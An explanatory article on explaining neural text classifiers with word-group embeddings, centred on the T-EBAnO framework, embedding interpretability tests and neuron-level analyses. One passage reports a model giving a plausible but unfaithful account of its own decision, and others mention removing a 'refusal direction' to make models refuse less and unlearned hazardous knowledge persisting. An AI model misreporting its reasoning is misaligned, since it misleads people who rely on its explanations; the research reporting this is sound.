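# Explaining neural text models with word and phrase embeddings

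## Text models, embeddings and explanations

A neural text model is a neural network that takes in text and returns an output, such as a topic label, a translation or the next word. The network converts each word into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers) called an embedding. Words with related uses tend to have similar embeddings. One family of explanation methods uses this similarity to group the words in a text, then removes a group and measures how much the output changes.

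The most fully worked example is T-EBAnO (Text-Explaining BlAck-box mOdels), a framework from the Politecnico di Torino. *Trusting deep learning natural-language models via local and global explanations* (Ventura, Greco and colleagues, 2022) opens with a case that shows why such a tool is useful. A classifier trained to spot toxic comments gave a probability of 0.17 that "Politician-1 is an awesome man" was toxic, and 0.89 for "Politician-1 is an intellectual" (the label stands in for a real surname). Neither sentence is toxic, so the second prediction is wrong, but the probabilities don't show what caused the error.

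### From words to a verdict

A simpler case is a film review that reads, in full, "This film was very awful. I have never seen such a bad movie." Ventura and colleagues used BERT, a language model that Google researchers published in 2018, to classify it. They had trained BERT further on IMDB film reviews until it classified 86% of test reviews correctly. BERT labelled this review negative with a probability of 0.99.

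The model first splits the text into tokens, the units it works on. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, which is too few for every English word. The tokenizer therefore keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones, such as "lossless" into "loss" and "less" (*Pretraining without Wordpieces*, 2022). The words of the film review are all common, so it keeps them whole. The tokenizer also puts a special classification token at the front, which corresponds to no word but becomes important at the end.

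The model then creates a first embedding for each token. It looks the token up in a table that holds one learned vector per vocabulary entry, then adds a vector for the token's position and another that marks which of two input texts it belongs to. At this stage the vector for "bad" contains no information about "movie". The model's layers add that information through self-attention, in which each layer revises the vector at every position by mixing in information from the other positions. The smaller version of BERT has twelve layers, and each outputs one vector of 768 numbers per token. The explanations are built from these inner-layer vectors.

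After the last layer, only the vector at the classification token goes on to the verdict. A small matrix, learned during the training on reviews, turns it into one score per label, *a* for negative and *b* for positive. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

p(negative) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

A probability of 0.99 means that *a* exceeds *b* by about 4.6. The words "awful" and "bad" can contribute to that gap only by affecting the classification token through the layers.

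The vector in the lookup table is a static embedding, so "bad" has the same vector in "such a bad movie" and in "not bad at all". Many older systems started from static embeddings, as does the toxicity classifier above, which uses a ready-made set called GloVe. An inner-layer vector is a contextual embedding. It depends on the surrounding text, so the two occurrences of "bad" get different vectors. Contextual embeddings are attractive for explaining a single prediction because they reflect how the model represents a word in that text rather than in English generally.

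BERT is an encoder, so each position draws on the text on both sides of it. In a decoder-only model, the design behind GPT and most chatbots, each position draws only on the text to its left, which suits the model to producing text one token at a time. This affects comparisons between vectors, because a decoder's vectors for later words are built from more context than its vectors for earlier words. If "bad movie" comes after "awful" in a review, an encoder's vector for "awful" can reflect the later phrase, but a decoder's cannot. Only the last position in a decoder can draw on the whole review.

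Decoder-only models are now used for classification too. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter et al., 2026) studies classifiers made from the Gemma and Qwen language models, which return a probability for each permitted answer in a single pass, without generating text. The simplest way to build one is to rescale the model's next-token scores over the permitted answers. The resulting probabilities need explaining as much as BERT's 0.99 does.

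### Local explanations, global explanations and features

An explanation of that 0.99 is local because it covers one prediction on one text. A global explanation describes how a model behaves over many texts. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021) gives the decision tree as the classic model that people can understand globally, because a reader can follow its branches to every possible outcome. Nobody can do that with the 110 million parameters of BERT's smaller version. T-EBAnO instead builds its global explanations from many local ones.

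Most local explanations of text assign influence to features, the units into which the explanation divides the input. A feature can be a token, a word, a sentence, all the adjectives in the text, or a set of words grouped by an algorithm. The method's designer chooses the kind of feature before measuring anything, and this choice limits what the explanation can report.

### Where single words fall short

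The obvious feature is the single word, and the obvious measurement is to leave it out:

influence of word *j* = p(label | text) − p(label | text without *j*)

These scores often appear as a heat map, with more influential words in stronger colours. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, note that such maps rely on the assumption that the parts of a text contribute independently of one another. They describe this assumption as common but do not endorse it.

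Methods that score each word separately explain negation poorly. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", where such methods give both "never" and "fails" positive scores. The score for "never" is justified, because masking that word alone changes the prediction from positive to negative. But a reader who sees a positive score for "fails" can't tell that it comes from the double negative.

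Repetition causes the opposite problem, giving influential words a score of zero. A hypothetical classifier might give "negative" a probability of 0.99 whenever a text contains "awful" or "bad", and 0.05 otherwise. Removing either word from the film review leaves the other, so both words score zero, but removing both lowers the probability by 0.94. BERT behaves somewhat like this classifier. Its label stayed negative when Ventura and colleagues deleted the entire first sentence, but turned positive when they deleted the two adjectives.

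The problem is worse in long texts, because they offer more ways of saying the same thing. Ventura and colleagues give the example of a rambling complaint about a Barbara Stanwyck comedy, which BERT labelled negative, again with a probability of 0.99. Removing every adjective did not change the label, nor did removing every verb, but removing both flipped it. That last removal deletes so much of the review that the flip is weak evidence about which words mattered, but the results do show that the label did not depend on either class of word alone. The verb "trivialized" was in every set of words whose removal flipped the label, but it was also in the set of verbs whose removal did not.

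Larger units do not solve the problem by themselves. Cheng and colleagues applied the leave-one-out measurement to sentences, table rows and similar pieces of a document, and compared it with their own method, which uses the model's attention weights. The two methods performed roughly equally well where removing one piece could change the prediction substantially. Leave-one-out did worse in other cases, including documents that contained the same evidence twice. Both methods were scored against evidence that human annotators had marked as relevant, so the comparison shows which method better finds useful passages, and only indirectly which one better reflects the model's behavior.

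Explaining these examples requires a feature that groups words that work together. Sometimes the words form a span, an unbroken run of tokens. A span that forms a unit of meaning is a phrase. *CafGa* (2025) gives the example "made it worth it", a cue that no single word carries. In other cases the words are scattered. "Awful" and "bad" are in different sentences with six words between them, so only a word group, a set whose members need not be adjacent, can hold both.

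Searching for such sets by brute force becomes infeasible as texts get longer. The thirteen-word film review has 8,191 possible groups of words, and a 200-word review has more than 10^60. Kang and colleagues use only the model's responses to masked inputs. They assume that only a few combinations matter, design the patterns of masked words accordingly, and recover the important combinations from the responses, for inputs of up to about 1,000 features. Embedding-based methods instead use the model's internal representations for clues about which words belong together.

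### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reports what the model's outcome depended on, and its plausibility is how convincing it looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that confusing the two is dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning that played no part in the prediction.

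*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a plausible but misleading explanation from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The researchers gave the model a driving dilemma in which staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model stayed on course and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, the model swerved. Its two choices fit a preference for sparing women much better than the stated principle. Across the models in the study, between 5 and 15% of explanations led all five other models that read them to mispredict the explaining model's answer to a closely related question. On average, though, the explanations made such predictions more accurate.

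An explanation can also be accurate even when it looks implausible. BERT labelled another film review negative although its author liked the film, and Ventura and colleagues found that deleting both occurrences of the word "there" changed the label to positive. The word is an absurd reason to call a review negative, but the prediction does seem to have depended on it, which gave the researchers grounds to distrust the prediction. An explanation method that kept only sensible-looking words would have hidden this fault.

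Faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of what happens in the network, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be strictly faithful on every input. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs.

### The argument for grouping words by their embeddings

The case for T-EBAnO's word groups comes down to three premises, which its developers state at various points and not as a list:

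1. Closeness in the embedding space reflects relatedness. If the vectors of two words lie near each other, the words have something in common.
2. The model treats related words alike. In the developers' phrase, words with similar vectors "are considered highly correlated by the model", so a group of them probably acts on the prediction as a unit.
3. Perturbing a group shows what the outcome depended on. To perturb is to make a deliberate change, here usually a deletion. If the probability of the label falls, the group supported the label; if it rises, the group counted against it; if it hardly moves, the group was irrelevant.

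The claim about perturbation does not depend on the claims about closeness and like treatment. Whichever words someone deletes, the change in probability is a real response of the model. However, Sun (2026) cautions in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that such interventions can produce inputs unlike those the model normally receives, or remove useful context. Closeness and like treatment determine which few of the 8,191 possible groups get tested. If both claims were false, each measurement would still be correct for its group, but there would be no particular reason to expect the search to find the groups that mattered.

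Words can also be related in different ways. "Film" and "movie" are related in meaning, "awful" and "bad" in the opinion they express, and "was" and "have" in grammar. Shared opinion is the most useful of these to a sentiment classifier, but it is not guaranteed to be the similarity that dominates the classifier's vectors. The group that T-EBAnO picked out of the film review was a mixture of "was", "awful", "bad" and "movie".

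As with single words, deleting a relevant group may not change the probability if another group has a similar meaning, such as when one contains "awful" and the other contains "bad". T-EBAnO partly addresses this by also deleting groups two at a time.

The approach began with images, when Ventura, Cerquitelli and Giacalone (2018) introduced EBAnO in *Black-Box Model Explained Through an Assessment of Its Interpretable Features*. EBAnO clustered the inner-layer vectors of an image, perturbed the resulting regions, and measured the effect on the image classifier's prediction. Ventura, Greco and colleagues (2021) presented the version for text in a June 2021 preprint, *Explaining the Deep Natural Language Processing by Mining Textual Interpretable Features*. They already criticised the use of single words and proposed grouping "semantically correlated portions of text" instead. The journal article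 followed in June 2022, with tests on more models and tasks and a survey of human judgements.

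## Checking whether an embedding space is interpretable

T-EBAnO's first premise is that words with close vectors are related. Ventura and colleagues support it in only one sentence of their 2021 preprint, where they write that textual embeddings have "interesting interpretable properties" and cite a single earlier study, which is about sentences.

People who call an embedding space interpretable can mean three quite different things:

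1. Near neighbours are related. This is the claim that T-EBAnO needs.
2. Directions carry relations or properties. Moving a vector a certain way changes one thing about the word, such as how negative it is.
3. Single coordinates have a nameable meaning. The 217th of BERT's 768 numbers, say, measures something that a person could put a name to.

A space can have meaningful neighbours and directions even when its individual coordinates have no simple meaning. For example, a space might have two coordinates, one for how negative a word is and one for how much it has to do with film, with "awful" at (1, 0) and "movie" at (0, 1). Rotating the space by 45 degrees moves "awful" to (0.71, 0.71) and "movie" to (−0.71, 0.71). Every distance stays the same, so each word keeps its neighbours, and negativity still has a direction, now along a diagonal. But each coordinate now mixes negativity with relevance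 to film, so neither has a simple name.

### Near neighbours

The usual test is to pick a word, rank the other words by their similarity to it, and read the top of the list. The standard measure is cosine similarity:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the words nearest to "awful" by this measure are "terrible" and "dreadful", the space passes the interpretability check.

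Neighbour lists are easy to read but also easy to cherry-pick, and they don't show how the neighbours are related. Static embeddings are learned from which words occur together, and "good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts, so their embeddings are often close. A reader would accept the two words as related, but a group that contains both is nearly useless for explaining a sentiment classifier, because deleting it removes evidence for both labels.

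Some evidence suggests that neighbourhoods are more consistent across models than the overall layout of the embedding space. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) reviews the debate over whether separately trained models arrive at the same internal organisation. When Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected the usual similarity measures for model size, the evidence for global agreement became much weaker, but agreement about which items are near each other persisted. Neighbourhoods are therefore sensible to build on, but not necessarily readable. As Pierucci and colleagues note, two models could converge on the same distinction without any person being able to describe it.

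### Directions

The best-known evidence for meaningful directions is an analogy from Word2Vec, a 2013 method for producing static embeddings. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point close to "queen".

The analogy test is weaker than it looks because the usual scoring rule excludes the three words in the question. Suppose "king" is at (10, 1), "queen" at (10, 3), "man" at (0, 1) and "woman" at (0, 1.5). Then "king" − "man" + "woman" is (10, 1.5), and the nearest word is "king". The rule excludes "king", so the answer becomes "queen" and the analogy counts as solved. Swapping "man" and "woman" gives (10, 0.5), and the answer is still "queen". The arithmetic hardly matters in this space, because "queen" is the answer only as the nearest neighbour of "king", so the test has measured neighbours again. A fairer version would allow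 the question words as answers, or report how often the nearest neighbour, without the arithmetic, gives the same answer.

Analogy arithmetic also needs one vector per word, so it doesn't carry over directly to inner-layer vectors.

Property prediction is a more systematic test. Psychologists have compiled feature norms, which list the properties that people associate with words. A researcher can train a simple model to predict those properties from a word's embedding. A linear model finds one direction for each property and predicts the strength of a property such as "has fur" as a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates. Researchers have often taken accurate predictions as evidence that the embedding contains the property.

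In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) checked that inference by running the same procedure on scrambled norms. They used BERT's vectors at layer 0, before the model has added any context, and three sets of norms. The McRae norms cover 541 concepts and 2,526 properties, and the Buchanan norms cover 4,436 concepts and 3,981 properties. The Binder norms give 535 concepts a value on each of 62 continuous scales. For the shuffled control, they assigned properties at random, preserving only the range of the values and the proportion of zeros. They also estimated a ceiling for each set by predicting the norms from themselves. The ceiling is below a perfect score because the tables consist mostly of zeros and the method reduces the data to a small number of dimensions.

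The scores for McRae and Buchanan compare each word's ten strongest predicted properties with the ones people listed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores for Binder are rank correlations.

| Norms | Real | Ceiling | Shuffled | Ceiling for shuffled | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Binder | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

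In Abdelhalim and colleagues' table, the real norms scored roughly 2.5 to 3 times as high as the shuffled ones in every set. These results don't support their claim that the shuffled norms reached "nearly the same scores" as the real ones, or their conclusion that artefacts of the data and the method produce the high scores. Dividing each score by its own ceiling narrows the gap, but the real norms still score higher, at 93% against 77% for McRae and 82% against 51% for Binder.

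The experiment does show that the usual baseline, a table of random numbers, is too easy to beat. Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) had found 0.25 for the real McRae norms and 0.01 for random numbers in *Prediction is not Explanation*, an earlier paper from the same group. They rightly warned that such a gap was not sufficient evidence of shared knowledge. The margin falls from 0.24 to 0.15 when the real norms are compared with shuffled norms instead.

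Two further controls are harder to interpret. In one, the researchers replaced the correct categories of the McRae concepts with random ones, so that a dog might count as a vehicle, and the score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. They take this as a sign that the method is insensitive to meaning. But they left every other property unchanged, so much of what the score measures stayed the same. In the other, they replaced the Binder ratings with differences in word length, and the predictions still correlated strongly with the target. Word length has nothing to do with meaning, but an embedding may well contain it, if only because the tokenizer splits long words more often. If so, the method found information that was in the vectors, though not information anyone would want in an explanation.

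The same study's results are more encouraging for methods that rely on neighbours. Abdelhalim and colleagues also scored how well the predictions preserved each word's ten nearest neighbours. The real norms scored 0.37, 0.18 and 0.56 on the three sets, against 0.19, 0.02 and 0.19 for the shuffled ones. The researchers conclude that the mapping reproduces geometric similarity and does not decode properties. T-EBAnO needs only the similarity. However, the result covers only layer-0 vectors, and the researchers doubt that vectors in deeper layers still correspond to single words.

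Prediction shows at most that a direction exists. Changing the vector and watching how the model responds gives stronger evidence. To remove a direction *d* of length 1 from a vector *v*, a researcher subtracts the part of *v* that lies along it:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *d*) *d*

Pierucci and colleagues describe how Arditi and colleagues found such a direction for refusal in language models. Removing it made the models refuse much less, and adding it made them refuse more. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models store many high-level properties this way.

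The hypothesis covers many cases, but not all. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange weekdays and months in circles and use these circles in calendar arithmetic. Monday is still next to Tuesday on the circle, so a word's neighbours are informative here even though no single direction runs from Monday to Sunday. When the tokenizer splits a word, another proposal represents it as an ordered set of vectors, one per piece. If this is right, averaging those vectors into one loses information.

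### Coordinates

The intruder test checks whether a coordinate has a recognisable meaning. A judge sees five items, four of which belong together according to the embedding, and has to pick out the one that doesn't. If judges usually succeed, the coordinate corresponds to something people can recognise.

The test is slow and expensive because it needs people. In *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*, which Ventura and colleagues cite, Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018) devised an automatic substitute. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a sentence into a vector and tries to rebuild the sentence from it. One version was trained on more than 600,000 image captions and another on more than 500,000 sentences of film dialogue. The basic model gave each sentence a dense vector of 500 numbers, nearly all of them nonzero.

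The researchers suspected that coordinates would be easier to read if each sentence used only a few of them. They tried several ways of making the vectors sparse. One, called sparse coding, leaves the trained autoencoder alone and re-expresses each dense vector *z* afterwards:

*z* ≈ *e*₁*u*₁ + *e*₂*u*₂ + … + *e*₂₀₀₀*u*₂₀₀₀, with at most *k* of the *e* values different from zero

The *u* vectors are a learned dictionary of 2,000 directions in the dense space, and the *e* values are the sentence's new coordinates. With *k* = 15, fifteen dictionary entries represent the whole sentence. The k-sparse model instead applies this limit during training. The network keeps the *k* largest values in each vector, sets the others to zero, and is trained to rebuild the sentence from what remains.

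To score a coordinate *d*, Trifonov and colleagues took the *n* sentences with the highest values on it, usually ten, and averaged the similarity of every pair:

coh(*d*) = 2 / (*n*(*n* − 1)) × Σ sim(*x*ₚ, *x*_q), summed over all pairs *p* < *q*

Here *x*ₚ is the sentence that ranks *p*-th on the coordinate. Ten sentences make 45 pairs, and the model's score is the mean over all its coordinates. The most informative of the three similarity measures was the negative of the Word Mover's Distance, which is how far the words of one sentence would have to move through the Word2Vec space to become the words of the other. Scores are therefore negative, and closer to zero is better. The measure relies on neighbours in Word2Vec being related, so this test of coordinates assumes the claim about neighbours without testing it.

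A coordinate whose top captions all describe someone surfing scored −1.47. One about people, animals and things lying on something scored −2.32, and one that mostly picked out parked vehicles scored −2.83. A coordinate with no theme that the researchers could find scored −3.12, the same as the average for random pairs of captions. The measure misses patterns in function words because the researchers remove those words before scoring. A coordinate for captions that begin with "there is a" therefore scored −3.47, worse than chance, even though the pattern is obvious from reading the captions.

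For the captions, the dense model averaged −3.00, barely better than random pairs. The sparse models improved on this modestly, with sparse coding reaching −2.86 at its best setting and the k-sparse model −2.85. The researchers estimated that related captions usually scored between −2.8 and −2.2, so even in the best models the average coordinate fell just short of that range. When they replaced each coordinate's top ten sentences with ten random ones that had a non-zero value on it, sparse coding's score dropped to −3.06. For many coordinates, then, the theme holds among the top-ranked sentences but fades further down the ranking.

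On the film dialogue, sparsity helped only when it was built into training. Random pairs averaged −2.06, the dense model −1.85 and the model trained with sparsity −1.76. Sparse coding, which makes the vectors sparse afterwards, averaged −1.88. Sparsity also reduced accuracy somewhat. One k-sparse model turned a caption about an open box containing four cucumbers into one about a box that "makes delicious doughnuts". In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the dense vectors scored 75.5%, the k-sparse ones 72.5% and the sparse-coded ones 59.7%.

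It is unclear how much of this helps T-EBAnO, which relies on how close dense word vectors from a classifier lie to each other. Trifonov and colleagues tested whether single coordinates have a theme, using sparse sentence vectors from a small recurrent network. Their closest match to T-EBAnO's vectors is the dense autoencoder. Its coordinates were the least readable on the captions, apart from those of some sparse variants that didn't work, and they never tested its neighbourhoods.

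This is a gap in the argument for T-EBAnO, not evidence against the method. The toy rotation shows that a space with unreadable coordinates can still have good neighbourhoods. T-EBAnO needs good neighbourhoods, but the citation only supports the readability of the coordinates. The method couldn't use readable coordinates anyway, because it applies principal component analysis before clustering the vectors, which replaces the original axes. The coherence formula would transfer easily, with the words of a group in place of the top-ranked sentences, provided that the word similarities came from somewhere other than the space under test.

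Embeddings can be designed to have readable coordinates. In *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) build embeddings in which each coordinate is the answer to a yes/no question, such as "Does the input mention time?" Their versions range from 213 questions in the coarsest to 13,914 in the finest. Using more questions improved text matching, clustering and retrieval, but left more answers for a person to read. These embeddings describe the text well enough, but they are separate from the inner-layer vectors of the classifier whose decision needs explaining.

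### What the neurons add

Several groups returned to the readability of single units in autumn 2026, this time studying neurons. A neuron in this work is not a coordinate of the embedding. Besides attention, each layer of a language model contains a block called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, define a neuron as one unit in the middle of that block, whose output is a single number, its activation. The neuron then contributes to the embedding by adding a fixed vector *w*, scaled by its activation *a*:

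*v* after the block = *v* before the block + *a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + …

The block builds the inner-layer vectors from a fixed set of directions. If the neurons are interpretable, people can name many of these directions, but the coordinates of the embedding may still be uninterpretable.

For years most researchers thought that neurons mixed concepts too thoroughly to be interpreted individually. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping directions. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other possible causes, including features that are cleanly separate but not aligned with the neurons, as in the rotated toy space.

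Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire helped establish the older view but now rejects it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he estimates from preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, where a neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the change to better tools and newer models.

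The essay presents itself as a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on what the auditor counts as "one thing". For example, one neuron responds strongly to stories about the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Whether that counts as one thing is a matter of taste. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch.

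In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, avoid part of the problem by looking at what a neuron adds to the embedding as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about password-cracking software and for another about the Gospels. The questions are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper in the first and John the Evangelist in the second. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

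They read the added vectors with the J-lens, a tool that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) designed in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to surface the concepts a model is ready to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues also report that a much larger volume of processing, which the model can't verbalise, underlies these concepts. The J-lens could miss a second contribution that doesn't correspond to any word, so the 1% is probably best read as measuring the nameable part of what neurons do.

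Tigges and colleagues tested neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few specialised blocks called experts, by setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero at each step. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of the neurons, a second model could tell passages that would activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, the trained add-on networks that most researchers had turned to instead.

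An explanation made of readable parts can still be too long to read. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to find out why a classifier treated the word "trivialized" as negative, however clear each one is. A handful of word groups explains the same prediction in much less detail, but a person can understand it.

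*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* offers contrasting evidence from AlexNet, an early image classifier. It finds that principal components, which are directions across many neurons, give more complete and more interpretable explanations than single neurons do. AlexNet is very different from a current language model, so the two sets of findings don't directly contradict each other. They do suggest that the readability of single neurons varies with the architecture, so finding it in a 2026 Qwen doesn't establish it for a 2018 BERT.

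### Information that is present but unused

All of these tests examine the contents of a vector, but a model can ignore much of what its vectors contain.

The last step of the film-review classifier makes this easy to see. If *h* is the final vector at the classification token, and *w*₋ and *w*₊ are the rows of the matrix that turns it into the scores *a* and *b*, the gap between the scores is

*a* − *b* = (*w*₋ − *w*₊) · *h* + a constant

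Only one direction in *h*, that of *w*₋ − *w*₊, affects the prediction. A researcher could train a probe that reads the lead actress's name from *h* with perfect accuracy, then erase that information from the other 767 dimensions, and the probability of "negative" would still be 0.99. More of the vector can matter at earlier layers, because later layers can convert one kind of information into another. Even there, a successful probe shows only that the information was available.

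Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that other researchers had trained to unlearn hazardous material about cybersecurity. With most of the methods they tested, the models did worse on questions about the material but apparently still contained the facts.

Interventions can show that a model uses a direction in its embedding space, which probes can't. The refusal direction passes this test because removing it changed the models' behaviour, and many neurons pass too. In the same study, Shone and Dunlap added neurons' fixed vectors to the embedding to steer the model. This worked about as well as steering methods that require training.

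The distinction matters for word groups because distance weights all directions equally, while some directions affect the model's verdict more than others. Two words can be close because of their grammar and still differ in the one respect that affects the verdict. Conversely, "awful" and "bad" might push the verdict the same way but be far apart because they differ in enough other respects. The later layers would have to treat identical vectors alike, and would treat vectors with very small differences nearly alike. But clustering only guarantees that the words in a group are closer to one another than to the rest of the text, and in a short review they may still be far apart.

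Deleting a group of words shows its effect on the model's classification even when nobody can say what the words have in common. Pierucci and colleagues point out more generally that researchers can locate a representation and measure its effects without being able to name it. In the complaint about the Barbara Stanwyck comedy, for example, T-EBAnO found a group that Ventura and colleagues describe as an "apparently random pool of words", scattered over different sentences and parts of speech. Deleting it changed BERT's classification from negative to positive.

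## Choosing layers and preparing the vectors

T-EBAnO needs one vector per word before it can group the words of a review. BERT produces twelve vectors for every token, one from each layer, so the user has to choose layers and combine their vectors. These choices affect which words have similar vectors, and therefore which groups the method tests.

### The recipe for BERT

Ventura and colleagues get from BERT's output to one short vector per word in four steps:

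| Operation | Size of the array afterwards |
|---|---|
| Take the output of layers 9 to 12 | word pieces × 768 × 4 |
| Add up the four layers | word pieces × 768 |
| Average the pieces of each word | words × 768 |
| Apply principal component analysis | words × *c* |

Their article does not give a value for *c*. Greco (2019) chose 30 in *Explaining black-box models in the context of Natural Language Processing*, a master's thesis on an early version of the framework. With *c* set to 30, the thirteen-word film review shrinks from 39,936 numbers to 390, not counting punctuation and special tokens.

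Ventura and colleagues chose the last four layers as a compromise. They expected the first layers to be too general for the task and the last layer alone to be too specific. For the claim that late layers hold most of the context-specific information, they cite Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*

They cite the same paper for the summing, but Ethayarajh measured each layer separately and did not test sums. Greco gives a more modest reason: a sum makes the data smaller while still representing the word well. T-EBAnO also allows averaging or concatenation. Averaging should give the same groups as summing, because dividing every vector by four leaves the relative distances unchanged. Concatenation places the four vectors end to end, which preserves differences that a sum can erase. If two words differ by +1 on some coordinate in layer 9 and by −1 on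 the same coordinate in layer 12, the differences cancel in the sum but remain in the concatenated vector. However, concatenation uses 3,072 numbers per word instead of 768.

T-EBAnO deletes and displays whole words, so it has to merge the pieces of any word the tokenizer splits. If the tokenizer splits "lossless" into "loss" and "less", the word's vector is the average of the two pieces' vectors. By layer 9 each piece's vector contains information from the other, so their average is probably a better summary of the word there than it would be in the lookup table.

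Principal component analysis (PCA) then replaces the 768 coordinates with a smaller number of new ones. It finds the direction *w*₁ along which the vectors vary most, then the direction *w*₂ at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. If *m* is the mean vector, the new coordinates of a word with vector *v* are

*z*ₖ = (*v* − *m*) · *w*ₖ, for *k* = 1, …, *c*

Ventura and colleagues justify this step by the "sparse nature of data", which is puzzling because BERT's vectors are dense. Greco gives a clearer reason, which is that clustering works poorly in high-dimensional spaces. With hundreds of coordinates, a word's nearest and farthest neighbours are often at similar distances, so the boundaries between groups become arbitrary.

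Greco fitted the PCA to word vectors from randomly chosen reviews and stored it for use on new ones. A short review can have too few word vectors to supply 30 components on its own. The film review has 13, which vary in at most 12 directions around their mean. However, the stored directions describe how words vary across many reviews, which may differ from how they vary within one.

Greco also tried 50 components, and tried rescaling the vectors instead of applying PCA. After reading many examples, Greco judged that PCA gave more homogeneous groups and that 30 components worked better than 50. Reading examples is a reasonable way to start, but it's weak evidence for a setting that affects every later step.

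### Models other than BERT

T-EBAnO handles ALBERT, a smaller variant of BERT, in the same way, but it handles the toxicity classifier differently. That classifier is an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a text one word at a time. Its input layer looks up a static embedding of 300 numbers for each word, and two further layers combine the words in both directions. T-EBAnO uses only the input layer, so the array has the shape words × 300 × 1 and goes straight to PCA.

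The groups for this classifier therefore ignore context, and every occurrence of "bad" in a text goes into the same group. The grouping relies on the general word similarities in GloVe, plus any changes that training made to the lookup table. It uses nothing that the LSTM layers compute, although Ventura and colleagues present the method as mining the knowledge in a model's hidden layers. The influence scores still come from the full classifier, but there is less reason to think that the groups reflect how the model treats the words in that text.

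### What changes with depth

Ethayarajh's 2019 study is the usual reference for how vectors change from layer to layer. It covered BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an earlier LSTM-based model, using sentences in which the same words recur in different contexts. For a word with *n* occurrences, whose vectors at some layer are *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, self-similarity is the average cosine over all pairs:

SelfSim = 2 / (*n*(*n* − 1)) × Σ cos(*u*ⱼ, *u*ₖ), summed over all pairs *j* < *k*

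A self-similarity of 1 means that context has no effect on a word's vector. Average self-similarity was lower in the upper layers of all three models, so vectors from those layers depended more on context. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest values, although their meanings hardly change. Ethayarajh concluded that a word's vectors vary because of the variety of contexts it appears in, not its number of meanings.

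However, the upper layers were worse at capturing which words are similar in general. Ethayarajh condensed each word's vectors at a given layer into one static vector, then compared the similarities between these static vectors with human judgements. On the SimLex-999 benchmark, BERT's first layer scored 0.315 and its last scored 0.233. Someone who wants "film" and "movie" in the same group might do better with an early layer.

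Ethayarajh found that the vectors for words in the same sentence became less alike in BERT's upper layers, whereas Sevastjanova and El-Assady, in *WEC-Explainer*, report that they became more alike. One possible reason is that Ethayarajh subtracted the similarity of randomly chosen words, which generally rises with depth. A measure without that correction could rise even if the words in a sentence were becoming less alike relative to random words. Sevastjanova and El-Assady also report the familiar pattern in BERT that similarity of spelling is most prominent in the early layers and part of speech in the middle ones. They found that the vectors for years hardly changed with context in any layer.

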